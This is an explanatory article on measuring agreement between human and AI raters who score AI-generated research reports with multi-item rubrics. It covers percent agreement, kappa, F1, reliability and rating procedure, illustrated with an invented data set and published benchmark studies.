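# Measuring agreement between raters who score AI-generated documents with a multi-item rubric

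## What rubric scores look like and what agreement between raters means

A rubric is a checklist of criteria for judging a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and AI researchers use them to score long documents written by language models, such as research reports and plans. A rater reads the document and records whether it meets each rubric item. The document's score is the number of items it meets.

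A rubric score is not very useful if it depends mainly on who did the rating. To check this, researchers have two or more raters score the same documents independently and measure how closely the scores match. The raters may be people, or one of them may be an AI grader, which is a language model prompted to score documents against the rubric (many papers call it an LLM judge). Researchers need to define "match" carefully, because the same set of ratings can match closely in one sense and badly in another.

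### Two rubrics

*ResearcherBench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested deep research systems, which are AI agents that search the web over many steps and then write a report, on 65 open questions in AI research. People with training in the field wrote a separate list of yes/no items for each question. Each item had to be easy to verify, independent of the other items, and specific enough for a clear pass or fail. The writers also gave each item a weight of 3 for a point at the core of the question, 2 for supporting material, or 1 for something nice to have. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which reused these rubrics, counted 931 items, an average of 14.3 per question.

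A report's total, which Xu and colleagues call its coverage score, is the weight of the items it meets divided by the weight of all the items:

coverage score = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of item i, and cᵢ is 1 if the report meets the item and 0 if it does not. Suppose a question has five items with weights 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and a report meets both items of weight 3 and one item of weight 1. Its coverage score is 7/10, or 0.70, although it meets only 60% of the items.

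*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one fixed rubric for every report on all 50 of its tasks. The rubric has seven dimensions of quality, which divide into 25 sub-dimensions. Two of the dimensions concern outside evidence, and for those a separate program checks the report's claims against its sources. The other five (fulfilling the request, analytical soundness, structure, format and style, and ethics) break down further into 46 criteria and then 101 items. Of these items, 66 are coverage items, about whether the required content is there, and 35 are quality items, about how well the report handles what is there. Each item gets a score from 1 to 10, or "not applicable".

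One criterion, for example, is whether the introduction presents the report's topic, problem and significance. It has one coverage item (are these parts present, with enough background?) and three quality items, on development, specificity and flow. To score the criterion, Han and colleagues average the coverage items, average the quality items, and then average the two results. If the coverage item gets 8 and the quality items get 7, 6 and 5, the criterion gets (8 + 6)/2 = 7, where a plain average of the four would give 6.5. The single coverage item therefore counts as much as the three quality items together. If two raters differ by three points on the coverage item, their criterion scores differ by 1.5 points, while the same difference on one quality item separates them by half a point.

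Some rubrics give raters more options than yes/no but fewer than a ten-point scale. In *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the AI grader chooses among "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied", and the researchers then treat the last two as one category when computing scores. Merging categories changes the agreement figure, because two raters who answer "partially" and "not" disagree on the three-way scale but agree on the two-way one. A reader therefore has to know which scale a published figure describes.

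### Documents by items by raters

A verdict is one rater's score on one item for one document, whatever the scale. The verdicts form a three-dimensional block indexed by document, item and rater. With a fixed rubric the block is complete, and item 12 is the same criterion in every document, so it makes sense to ask how well raters agree on it. If the rubric changes from question to question, each question has its own smaller block, and item 12 for one question is unrelated to item 12 for another.

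We can compare two raters' verdicts item by item or compare their document totals. The first comparison checks whether both raters gave the same verdict on the same item of the same document. The second adds up each rater's verdicts on a document and checks whether the totals match. The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose a rubric has ten items, and rater R1 passes a document only on items 1 to 5 while rater R2 passes it only on items 6 to 10. Both raters give the document 5 out of 10, so their totals agree perfectly even though they gave opposite verdicts on every item.

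The gap between two totals is the number of items that only R1 passed *minus* the number that only R2 passed. The number of conflicting verdicts is the *sum* of those two numbers. Disagreements in opposite directions therefore cancel in the totals, so two raters who each passed five items that the other failed have equal totals (5 − 5 = 0) despite ten conflicting verdicts (5 + 5 = 10).

The cancelling also happens in less contrived data. Take an invented set of six documents, D1 to D6, which R1 and R2 score on the same 20 yes/no items, all with equal weight:

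| Document | R1 total | R2 total | Both "met" | Only R1 "met" | Only R2 "met" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 14 | 15 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| D2 | 15 | 18 | 14 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| D3 | 16 | 16 | 13 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D4 | 17 | 14 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| D5 | 18 | 17 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| D6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| All | 83 | 82 | 66 | 17 | 16 | 21 |

The two raters each scored six documents on 20 items, which gives 120 pairs of verdicts. The last four figures in the bottom row count these pairs by outcome. Those four counts are enough to calculate percent agreement, the share of pairs in which the raters gave the same score, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects that share for chance. Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly the raters rank the documents, can be calculated from the two columns of totals alone.

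D3 is a milder version of the ten-item case. Both raters give it 16, but they conflict on six of its 20 items. Each rater failed the document on only four items, so at most eight verdicts could differ. The raters agree better on D1 than on D2 if judged by their totals, but worse if judged by their verdicts. Their totals are one point apart on D1 and three points apart on D2, while nine verdicts conflict on D1 and only five on D2.

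Some published studies compare raters' verdicts on individual items, others compare their overall scores, and a few do both. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two AI graders score reports with the ResearcherBench rubrics, the graders gave the same verdict on 78.5% of items, and the Spearman correlation between their scores per question ranged from 0.54 to 0.82. Han and colleagues had two experts read each of 45 reports, but asked each expert only for an overall score from 1 to 5. Their human data can therefore support claims about overall scores, but do not show whether two experts would agree on any of the 101 items.

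Researchers can also combine document scores into a score for each system. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday research tasks, annotators ranked 210 reports by seven AI systems. The human ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the rubric scores, which is the value obtained by comparing the two orderings of the seven systems. This is good evidence that the rubric ranks systems much as people do, but weaker evidence about any one report, because each system's rank is based on 30 reports and errors on single reports can largely cancel out.

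### Agreement, reliability and validity

So far "agreement" has meant giving the same score, which is easy to confuse with reliability. In *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2024) complain that medical researchers use the two words interchangeably. They define agreement as how close raters' scores for the same object are. Reliability is how well the scores distinguish between objects despite measurement error, and it depends on how varied the objects are.

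A formula makes the dependence plain. In classical test theory, as *We need to talk about reliability* sets it out, an observed score is a true score plus an error, and

reliability = σ²ₜ / (σ²ₜ + σ²ₑ)

where σ²ₜ is the variance of the true scores and σ²ₑ is the variance of the errors. Suppose raters' errors on a document total have a standard deviation of one point. If the documents' true totals have a standard deviation of three points, reliability is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.90. If the documents are more alike and their true totals have a standard deviation of one point, reliability is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. The raters are exactly as accurate in the second case as in the first. For this reason Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)*, describe agreement as an absolute measure and reliability as a relative one.

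Agreement can be high while reliability is low, and the reverse. If every document deserves 16 out of 20 and both raters always give 16, agreement is perfect, but the scores cannot distinguish one document from another. If R2 instead gives every document two points less than R1, the raters never agree on a total, yet they put the documents in the same order with the same distances between them. Whether that counts as reliable depends on the use. A strict rater is acceptable for picking the best of six reports, but not for deciding which reports score above 15 and should be published. *How to assess and compare inter-rater reliability, agreement and correlation of ratings*, which studies parents' and teachers' ratings of children's vocabulary, lists correlation as a third aspect. A constant difference in strictness does not affect correlation.

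Rao and Callison-Burch's data include an example close to the strict-rater case. Claude Sonnet-4.5, one of two AI graders, gave the deep research systems of OpenAI, Google and xAI average coverage scores of 0.62, 0.69 and 0.58, while Gemini-3-Flash gave them 0.77, 0.81 and 0.62. Gemini-3-Flash scored every system higher, by up to 0.15, but ranked them in the same order. That ranking is less certain than it looks, because the gap between the top two systems under Gemini-3-Flash was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.22).

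Scores are valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure, and raters can agree perfectly on scores that don't. For example, if a rubric only checked whether claims carry a citation, two careful raters would probably agree on nearly every item. But Xu and colleagues found that the share of claims with a citation had little to do with the quality of insight that their expert rubrics measure. OpenAI's system had the highest coverage score, 0.70, but had citations for only 34% of its claims, while Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro had a coverage score of 0.47 and citations for 68%. A rubric that only counted citations would have ranked these two systems in the opposite order.

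A rubric can also be valid for one purpose but not another. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write papers on open scientific problems, compared rubric verdicts with the judgments of scientists who had read the papers. The two matched in all 41 cases on whether a paper had followed the direction the scientists asked for. They matched on scientific quality and impact in about 69% of the cases that the rubric covered, with a wide margin of error. One expert objected that the papers "do not take the reader's hand", a complaint about narrative. More careful raters would not have fixed this, because the rubric had no item for narrative.

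Poor agreement does limit validity, however. If two raters give the same document very different scores, at least one score is wrong, regardless of what the rubric covers. High agreement removes this problem but does not show that the scores measure what they are meant to.

### What is different about machine-written documents

These ideas come from medicine, psychology and education, where raters score patients, pupils or exam scripts. Documents written by language models differ from these in a few ways that affect the agreement figures.

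AI-generated documents are nearly all fluent. In Han and colleagues' results, all 16 systems averaged between 6.65 and 8.11 out of 10 for format and style, but between 4.22 and 5.54 for fulfilling the request. On a yes/no rubric, nearly every document would meet an item about clear headings or correct sentences. Raters who pass every document agree on such items without much judgment, and the items do little to distinguish the documents. The important differences are in the reasoning and the facts, and fluent prose makes them harder to see. Han and colleagues wrote guidance for each task because they expected raters without expert knowledge, including AI graders, to miss subtle errors.

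It is also easy to generate many documents from one prompt. DEER, for example, has 16 reports for each of its 50 prompts. Reports on the same prompt tend to resemble each other, but how much is disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that when 25 language models each responded 50 times to a request for a metaphor about time, the responses fell into two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this result in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found one dominant metaphor with a long tail of others. They also argue that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt.

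Whatever the cause, if the documents in a set are alike, σ²ₜ is small, and reliability drops even though the raters work as carefully as before. The size of this effect in research reports is uncertain, because they are much longer than the metaphors and have more room to vary. Mixing easy and hard prompts can raise reliability by spreading out the totals, even though the raters are no better at telling apart two reports on the same prompt. A reliability figure from one prompt is therefore not comparable with a figure from fifty.

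Finally, language models sometimes fail to produce a complete report. A run may hit its length limit and stop halfway through a section, or the model may return a two-sentence refusal instead of a report. If the other documents are competent, the failed one becomes an outlier document, meaning that its scores lie far from those of all the others. A teacher usually notices when a student hands in a blank page, but a research group that generates several hundred reports overnight may not know about a failed one until a rater opens it.

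## Collecting ratings so that agreement can be measured

To measure agreement, researchers need at least two raters to score the same items of the same documents independently. Giving half of the documents to one rater and half to another is faster, but it leaves no paired ratings to compare. Comparing the two raters' average scores does not help, because a difference could mean that one rater is stricter or that one half of the documents is worse.

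### Documents and raters

Ideally, every rater scores every document. If that isn't practical, one rater can score everything and a second can score a random sample. The sample has to be random because raters agree more on some documents than on others. In the invented data set, R1 and R2 disagree on 16 of their 40 pairs of verdicts (40%) for D1 and D4, but on only 6 of 40 (15%) for D5 and D6, so the disagreement rate would depend on which documents the second rater scored.

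Choosing documents for the second rater by convenience can easily bias the sample. If the first rater passes on only the documents that were hard to score, agreement will probably look worse than it is overall. If the researchers pick reports of similar quality, reliability drops because the true totals vary less. Drawing documents at random within each prompt and each system avoids both problems. The second rater should also score every item in each document, because scoring only ten random items from each would give plenty of pairs of verdicts but no document totals to compare.

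When two raters disagree, a third can show which of them is unusual by creating a majority. Adding raters also makes unanimity rarer. If each rater independently gives the usual verdict 90% of the time, two raters will both give it 81% of the time, but five will all give it only 59% of the time. The percentage of cases in which all raters agreed is therefore hard to interpret without the number of raters.

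Large projects often draw raters from a pool. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the logical quality of research reports, used 25 annotators, with three judging each case. With a pool, "rater 1" is a different person from one document to the next, so a statistic about two particular raters, such as Cohen's kappa, is unsuitable. Krippendorff's alpha is suitable because it allows for changing raters and missing scores. Researchers should also assign raters to documents at random. If a strict rater happens to get most of one system's reports, that system will look worse than it is.

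### The number of categories

Raters also need to know which scores they can give. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,593 rubric items for 101 research prompts. Raters could mark each item satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Nine experts judged 303 reports from three commercial deep research systems. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same reports, and Sharma and colleagues compared each model's verdicts with the experts' using macro F1.

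Macro F1 treats one rater's verdicts as correct and checks the other rater against them, one category at a time. Precision is the share of the second rater's uses of a category that were correct. Recall is the share of the correct uses that the second rater found. The two combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

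This example treats R1's verdicts in the invented data as correct. R2 marked 82 items "met", and R1 agreed on 66 of them, so precision is 66/82 = 0.80. R1 marked 83 items "met", so recall is 66/83 = 0.80, and F1 for "met" is also 0.80. For "not met", precision is 21/38 = 0.55, recall is 21/37 = 0.57, and F1 is 0.56. Macro F1, the average of the two F1 scores, is 0.68. It doesn't show that the raters match much better on "met" than on "not met".

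Sharma and colleagues report that their AI graders had macro F1 scores of 0.53 to 0.57 with three categories and 0.72 to 0.76 with two. They conclude that partial credit introduces ambiguity without making the scores more discriminating. But they got the two-category verdicts by relabelling "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". This raises agreement mechanically, because merging categories can only remove disagreements.

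The merger would raise macro F1 even for a grader that guesses. Suppose the experts use the three verdicts equally often and the grader picks one at random. Precision and recall are 1/3 for every category, so macro F1 is 0.33. After the merger, F1 is still 1/3 for "satisfied" but 2/3 for the combined category, so macro F1 rises by 0.17 to 0.50. Sharma and colleagues' graders gained between 0.16 and 0.22. A gain of this size is therefore possible without any improvement in the scale, although the example doesn't estimate how much of the real gain came from the merger alone, because the experts probably didn't use the three verdicts equally often.

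A fair test would randomly assign raters to a two-verdict or a three-verdict form, merge the three verdicts into two, and compare agreement in the two groups. If raters with the two-verdict form agreed more, the simpler scale would have helped them. Without such a test, collecting three verdicts is the safer choice, because researchers can merge categories later but can't split them. The drawback is that raters have to judge two boundaries on every item. In Sharma and colleagues' results, the systems ranked the same on both scales, with Gemini's first, OpenAI's second and Perplexity's third.

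### The wording of the rubric

An item such as "the analysis is sound" leaves each rater to decide what "sound" means. Zhao and colleagues tested how much written guidance helps. Trained annotators compared pairs of reports and said which was more logical, or that the two were tied. They did this without a rubric, with general definitions of eight dimensions of logical quality, and with a rubric written for the particular pair. A random sample of 200 cases gave these results:

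| Guidance | Fleiss' kappa | Average agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.37 | 70.1% |
| General rubric | 0.67 | 78.7% |
| Context-specific rubric | 0.71 | 81.7% |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more raters. Like Cohen's kappa, it is the observed agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

Most of the improvement came from having any rubric. With the general rubric, kappa nearly doubled, although the share of matching answers rose by less than nine percentage points. The agreement expected by chance, calculated from the two columns, was about 53% without a rubric and 36% with the general one, which implies that annotators with a rubric spread their answers more evenly over the three options. Part of the rise in kappa comes from this more even spread rather than from extra matches.

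The context-specific rubric added only three more points, which may be chance in a sample of 200. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote this rubric after reading both reports, giving for each dimension a question to ask, pointers to the relevant passages, and examples of good and bad handling. This weakens the result as evidence, because annotators directed to the same passages will tend to agree even if the decisive problem is elsewhere. The annotators were also choosing between two reports, so the gains may differ for yes/no verdicts on a checklist.

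Guidance didn't help equally on every dimension. Kappa for internal consistency was only 0.35 with the general rubric and 0.42 with the specific one, compared with 0.74 and 0.78 for sufficiency of evidence. A clearer definition does little to help raters find contradictions, which can require comparing statements many pages apart.

Adding short examples is an easier way to clarify an item. When Sharma and colleagues added a few in brackets after each item, macro F1 between AI graders and experts rose by 0.01 to 0.03 on the two-category scale. Having a language model expand and rephrase the items instead lowered macro F1 by about 0.2, to between 0.51 and 0.56. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the rewriting shifted the items' meaning and emphasis.

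Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, studied edits of this kind on student essays and responses to short instructions. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which runs from -1 to 1 and reflects how often two raters put a pair of documents in the same order. Adding examples and context and scoring each criterion separately always improved GPT-4o's agreement with people on the essay criteria. The largest gain was from 0.44 to 0.55, for word choice on one essay task, and the smallest was from 0.696 to 0.698. The benefit was less consistent for the other grader, Llama 3.1 70B. On the same word-choice criterion, its tau was 0.55 when it scored each criterion separately and 0.51 when it also had the examples and context.

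Complex rubrics seemed to lower agreement. GPT-4o's tau with human scores was 0.44 on an essay task whose overall rubric combined several difficult decisions, and 0.63 and 0.70 on two tasks with simpler rubrics. Splitting the complex rubric into criteria helped slightly on four of the five criteria, while splitting the simpler ones mostly hurt. The evidence is tentative because it comes from only three tasks, which also differed in topic and essay type.

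The human scores in this study came from existing data sets, and only the AI graders received the edited rubrics. The results therefore show how to bring an AI grader's scores closer to people's scores, but not whether the same edits would bring two people's scores closer to each other. Giving raters different instructions also makes it impossible to tell whether conflicting scores come from the raters or the instructions.

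### Scoring blind

Agreement is informative only if each rater scored independently. Suppose R2 can see R1's scores and copies 22 of the 33 verdicts on which they would have disagreed. The number of disagreements falls from 33 to 11, but neither rater has become more accurate. No later calculation can separate the copied verdicts from the independent ones.

A language model's suggestions have the same effect. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) showed this in an experiment with 410 online workers. They labelled 200 quotes from community conversations about COVID-19 using a list of 20 labels, with five people labelling each quote. One group worked unaided. Other groups saw GPT-4's labels as a line of text, as a line of text that named AI as the source, or as highlighted options in the form.

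In the unaided group, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen were also applied by a majority of the five people, compared with 81% to 87% in the groups that saw GPT-4's labels. The share applied by all five people rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the labels were already highlighted. Measured agreement between these people would have been much higher in the groups that saw the labels, but much of the increase came from seeing the same suggestions.

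The suggestions also made the model look better. GPT-4's average F1 across the labels was 0.47 when measured against the unaided majority and 0.79 when measured against people who had seen its text suggestions. People took longer with GPT-4's help, at 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 without it, though part of the difference may come from an extra question about the suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues note that crowdworkers may be especially easy to influence and that experts might resist more. The quotes were short and open to interpretation, so the effect could be smaller for an item like "the report states its sample size".

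This matters for the common practice of checking an AI grader by showing people its verdicts and asking whether they are acceptable. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for the grader that scored DualGraph, their deep research system. They randomly chose ten reports, five by DualGraph and five by OpenAI's system, with 254 criteria in total. Five people with research experience read each report and a reference report, without knowing which system had written which. They then marked the grader's score and reasoning on each criterion as "reasonable" or "unreasonable".

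The five people endorsed the grader in 1,238 of 1,270 judgments (97.5%), and all five endorsed it on 225 criteria (88.6%). Gwet's AC1, a coefficient designed to stay high when one answer dominates, was 0.95. Shi and colleagues call this strong evidence that the grader is reliable.

Endorsement of the grader's scores is weaker evidence than blind scoring by the same people would have been. Someone who would have given a report 6 out of 10 can still call a 7 reasonable, so endorsement can hide differences that blind scoring would record. Readers also see the grader's reasons for its score before they have formed an opinion, and Schroeder and colleagues' results suggest that this influences them strongly. The AC1 of 0.95 measures how far the five people agreed with each other about what was reasonable, not how closely their own scores would have matched the grader's.

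The pattern of objections is another reason for doubt. The 32 objections were spread over 29 criteria, so at least 26 of those criteria drew an objection from only one reader. If each reader had objected to a random 2.5% of the verdicts, all five would have endorsed 0.975⁵ = 88.1% of them, almost exactly the reported figure. Fleiss' kappa, calculated from the same counts, is between 0.02 and 0.07, barely above chance. The grader may have made few clear mistakes, or the readers may have missed most of them, and the design can't distinguish between the two.

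The check makes it unlikely that the grader's verdicts were often absurd. To find out more, researchers could have people score the criteria before and after seeing the grader's verdicts, and save both answers. They could also reverse some of the grader's verdicts and count how many of the reversed ones people accept.

A rater's early impressions can also affect later scores. For example, a rater who dislikes a report's opening may be harsh on every later item. Huynh and colleagues found signs of something similar in AI graders. When GPT-4o answered all the yes/no questions about a response together, its answers leaned heavily towards "yes", and its tau with human scores was 0.17. When it answered each question separately, tau was 0.46. People can't realistically reread a long report for each of 20 items, but varying the order of documents and items between raters at least keeps early impressions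 from affecting the same items for every rater.

### Training raters and saving their verdicts

Raters usually train on practice documents. They score these alone, compare their verdicts, and discuss why they differ. The researchers then fix the instructions before the real scoring begins. The agreement figure must exclude the practice documents. If R1 and R2 had discussed D1 in training, settled their nine conflicts, and scored it again, the total would drop from 33 conflicts to 24 with no change on the other five documents.

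Zhao and colleagues gave their annotators a plain overview of the task, definitions and decision rules for each dimension, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable judgments. Training like this makes raters more consistent, but it also passes on the trainer's interpretation of the rubric. Two raters taught by the same trainer may agree with each other but not with a third who had only the written rubric. An agreement figure therefore applies to raters with similar training.

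Zhao and colleagues also monitored agreement during the scoring, which is a good way to notice that raters are drifting apart. But if researchers retrain the raters halfway through, the verdicts before and after come from different procedures, and a single agreement figure for both sets would not describe either one accurately.

Some projects add check questions to catch careless raters. Schroeder and colleagues had 15 people label 19 quotes in a pilot, then chose four check questions on which 13 or 14 of them had agreed. Questions this easy test attention rather than judgment. People failed 11.6% of the checks across all groups, with no significant difference between those who saw AI suggestions and those who didn't, so the checks didn't reveal that people were adopting the model's labels. It is reasonable to drop raters who fail such checks if the rule is set beforehand, but dropping those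 who often disagree with the majority raises agreement only by removing the disagreement.

After scoring, researchers usually want a single final verdict on each item. Zhao and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts, and an expert re-examined the cases without one. Agreement has to be calculated from the verdicts recorded *before* this step. If R1 and R2 discuss their 33 conflicts and overwrite their scores to match, the file will contain 120 matching pairs, and percent agreement will be 100%. Overwriting only some of them is harder to spot because the figure looks plausible. Keeping only the majority verdict also loses information, because a 3–2 split and a 5–0 vote are recorded identically.

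The simplest safeguard is to record each verdict in its own row, with the document, item, rater, score and rubric version, and to leave these entries unchanged once scoring ends. Verdicts settled afterwards go in a separate column. Skipped items need their own code, because a spreadsheet that turns blanks into zeros would record them as "not met". An item that only one rater scored would then count as agreement if that rater failed it and as disagreement if that rater passed it.

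The agreement between R1 and R2 shows how repeatable the verdicts of a rater working alone are. It doesn't show how repeatable the verdicts settled through discussion are, though these may well be more accurate than either rater's own. To measure their repeatability, a second pair of raters would have to score the same documents and settle their own conflicts without seeing the first pair's results.

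## Percent agreement: computing it and reading it

In the invented data, R1 and R2 both marked 66 items "met" and both marked 21 "not met". As a share of all 120 pairs of verdicts, that gives

percent agreement = (66 + 21) / 120 = 72.5%

Agreement varied widely around this average. Out of 20 items, the raters agreed on 11 for D1, 15 for D2, 14 for D3, 13 for D4, 15 for D5 and 19 for D6, a range of 55% to 95%. Agreement was highest on D6, the worst document, where the raters had little trouble failing almost every item. On the other five documents combined, they agreed on 68 of 100 items.

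### What the figure is good for

Percent agreement is easy to interpret. If R2 had scored these documents instead of R1, 27.5% of the verdicts would have been different, or an average of 5.5 of the 20 items per document. Unlike kappa, percent agreement also requires no assumption about how raters would behave if they were guessing.

The figure also puts a lower limit on the raters' errors, if we assume that every yes/no item has a correct answer. Exactly one rater is wrong in each conflict, so the 33 conflicts mean that at least 33 of the two raters' 240 verdicts were wrong, an average error rate of at least 13.75%. The true rate may be higher, because both raters can be wrong about the same item and still agree.

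If one rater's verdicts serve as the standard, the disagreement rate is the other rater's error rate. If an AI grader agrees with experts on 90% of items, about one in ten of its verdicts on new documents should differ from an expert's, as long as those documents resemble the ones in the test.

With very few items, raw counts are better than a percentage. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven items on a four-point scale. They gave five items the same score and differed by one point on the other two. Kappa for these ratings is 0.53 or 0.74, depending on how heavily it penalises small disagreements, and the paper calls the raw counts the more transparent summary. "Five of seven" is clearer than "71%" because changing one rating could move the percentage by 14 points.

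### Different calculations with the same name

Researchers use the word "agreement" for several other calculations, which can give very different results for the same ratings. These are four possibilities for the invented data:

| What counts as agreement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on an item | 87/120 | 72.5% |
| Same document total | 1/6 | 16.7% |
| Document totals within one point | 4/6 | 66.7% |
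| Closeness of document totals | 1 − 1.5/20 | 92.5% |

Only D3 has equal totals. The last row uses the average gap between the two totals, which is 1.5 points out of 20. It shows the highest agreement because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out and two totals are almost never close to 20 points apart.

On scales with more than two scores, exact agreement counts only identical scores, while adjacent agreement also counts scores one point apart. Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, had the language model GPT-OSS-120B score student essays from 0 to 4, using six prompts. With one prompt, the model gave 43.2% of 500 sixth-grade essays the same score as the human raters, and 91.2% a score within one point. Two trained people gave the same score to about 91.4% of essays. A reader who saw only 91.2% and 91.4%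 could conclude that the model agreed with people as often as they agreed with each other, although its exact agreement was less than half of theirs.

Adjacent agreement also favours raters who stick to the middle of the scale, because a 2 is within one point of every score except 0 and 4. GPT-OSS-120B overused the score of 2 with all six prompts. In the most extreme case, it gave a 2 to about 59% of the essays, compared with 20% for the human raters. Chance agreement is also higher on shorter scales. Two raters who pick scores from 0 to 4 at random will match exactly 20% of the time and come within one point 52% of the time. On a three-point scale, those figures rise to 33% and 78%.

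Grouping neighbouring scores into broader bands also raises percent agreement. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), average agreement among six reviewers was 69.3% on the original scores and 75.6% on the grouped ones. The 75.6% is an average over 15 pairs of reviewers, whose agreement ranged from 68.3% to 80.0%. Each reviewer's average agreement with the other five ranged from 72.8% to 78.0%.

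### Three or more raters

Percent agreement for more than two raters is usually the average over all pairs of raters, as Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008). With three raters, a unanimous item contributes three matching pairs, a 2–1 split contributes one, and a three-way split contributes none. The alternative is to count only the items on which all raters agreed.

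*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate both unanimous and average pairwise agreement. Three annotators chose among four labels for each of 100 items. All three agreed on 70 items, two of the three agreed on 25, and all three differed on 5. Unanimous agreement is therefore 70%, and average pairwise agreement is (70 × 3 + 25 × 1)/300 = 78.3%.

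The gap between unanimous agreement and average pairwise agreement grows as unanimity falls. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a test of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies, three people scored the correctness of 43 answers from 0 to 2. All three gave the same score to 24 answers (55.8%). If two of the three agreed on each of the other 19, average pairwise agreement was 70.5%.

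When a panel of people rates the documents, an AI grader's percent agreement also depends on which human standard researchers choose. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025) asked four medical experts to compare 246 pairs of AI-written summaries and say which was better or whether they were tied. GPT-4 made the same comparisons. It agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the experts' majority decision only 51.6% of the time.

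The first standard is easy to meet when experts disagree. All four experts gave the same answer for only 19.2% of the pairs. On the rest they gave at least two different answers, so a grader choosing at random among the three options would match one of them at least two times in three. Overall, random answers would match at least one expert about 60% of the time. The majority standard is stricter, but a grader that always answered "tie" would have done almost as well on it as GPT-4, because the experts' combined decision was a tie in 48.5% of cases on average.

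### Ties and missing verdicts

Leaving some cases out of the denominator can change percent agreement as much as changing the definition of a match. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. People made 4,270 comparisons between pairs of results, and an AI grader scored each result out of 100. In the 2,990 comparisons where people preferred one result, the grader gave that result the higher score 72.4% of the time. With ties included as a third possible answer, agreement was between 50.9% and 52.6%, depending on how close two grader scores had to be to count as a tie.

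Both calculations are legitimate. The first shows how often the grader picks the right winner when there is one, and the second also tests whether it recognises results that people consider equally good. *ReFigBench* also reports that two people agreed on only 59.1% of the comparisons made by more than one person, and concludes that the grader agrees with people more often than they agree with each other. That follows only if the 59.1% also leaves out ties. If it includes them, the matching figure for the grader is about 51–53%, and people agree with each other more often than with the grader.

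Missing verdicts cause a similar problem when raters skip the hard cases. If R2 had abstained on 12 of the 33 items where the raters conflict, agreement on the remaining pairs would be 87/108 = 80.6%, even though neither rater had become more accurate. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and they abstained more on questions they considered difficult. A figure calculated without the abstentions therefore describes an easier set of questions than the one the physicians received.

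Some exclusions are harmless. *Unjamming Deferrals* measured agreement on whether answers were grounded in the source documents for 39 questions instead of 43, because a filter had blocked the other four before the chatbot retrieved any documents, leaving the raters nothing to judge. It is safest to report how many pairs were left out and why, so readers can decide whether the exclusions matter.

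### When one verdict dominates

The main weakness of percent agreement is that raters can reach high agreement by guessing. Suppose two raters each mark 90% of items "met" but choose the items at random, without reading the documents. Both will mark an item "met" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "not met" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so they will agree on 82% of items. This is higher than the 72.5% for R1 and R2, who did read the documents.

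The result depends on how lopsided the verdicts are. If both raters mark a share p of items "met" at random, their expected agreement is p² + (1 − p)²:

| Share marked "met" | Agreement from guessing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 90.5% |

Artstein and Poesio use the last case to show that 90% observed agreement can be slightly worse than chance. Nearly every AI-generated report meets rubric items about headings or grammar, so such items can come close to this case.

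The guessing raters' 82% agreement comes almost entirely from items that both passed. When one of them fails an item, the other fails it only 10% of the time, so their verdicts would be useless for finding a report's weaknesses. A simple check is to calculate agreement separately for each verdict. R2 failed 57% of the items that R1 failed (the recall for "not met" in the macro F1 example) but only 20% of the items that R1 passed (17 of 83), so these two raters were clearly responding to something in the documents.

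*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) sorted 7,763 failures in AI product recommendation by the stage at which they occurred, once for OpenAI and once for Anthropic. The two classifications matched in 95.1% of cases, but each put more than 96% of the failures in the first stage, so chance alone would produce 93.0% agreement. OpenAI's classification put 251 failures in later stages, and the published counts imply that Anthropic's gave the same stage for at most about 90 of them.

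Statistics that correct for chance, such as kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, can also be low or unstable when nearly every verdict is "no", even though the raters usually match. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports percent agreement, which helps to show whether the raters really are inconsistent.

### Reading published figures

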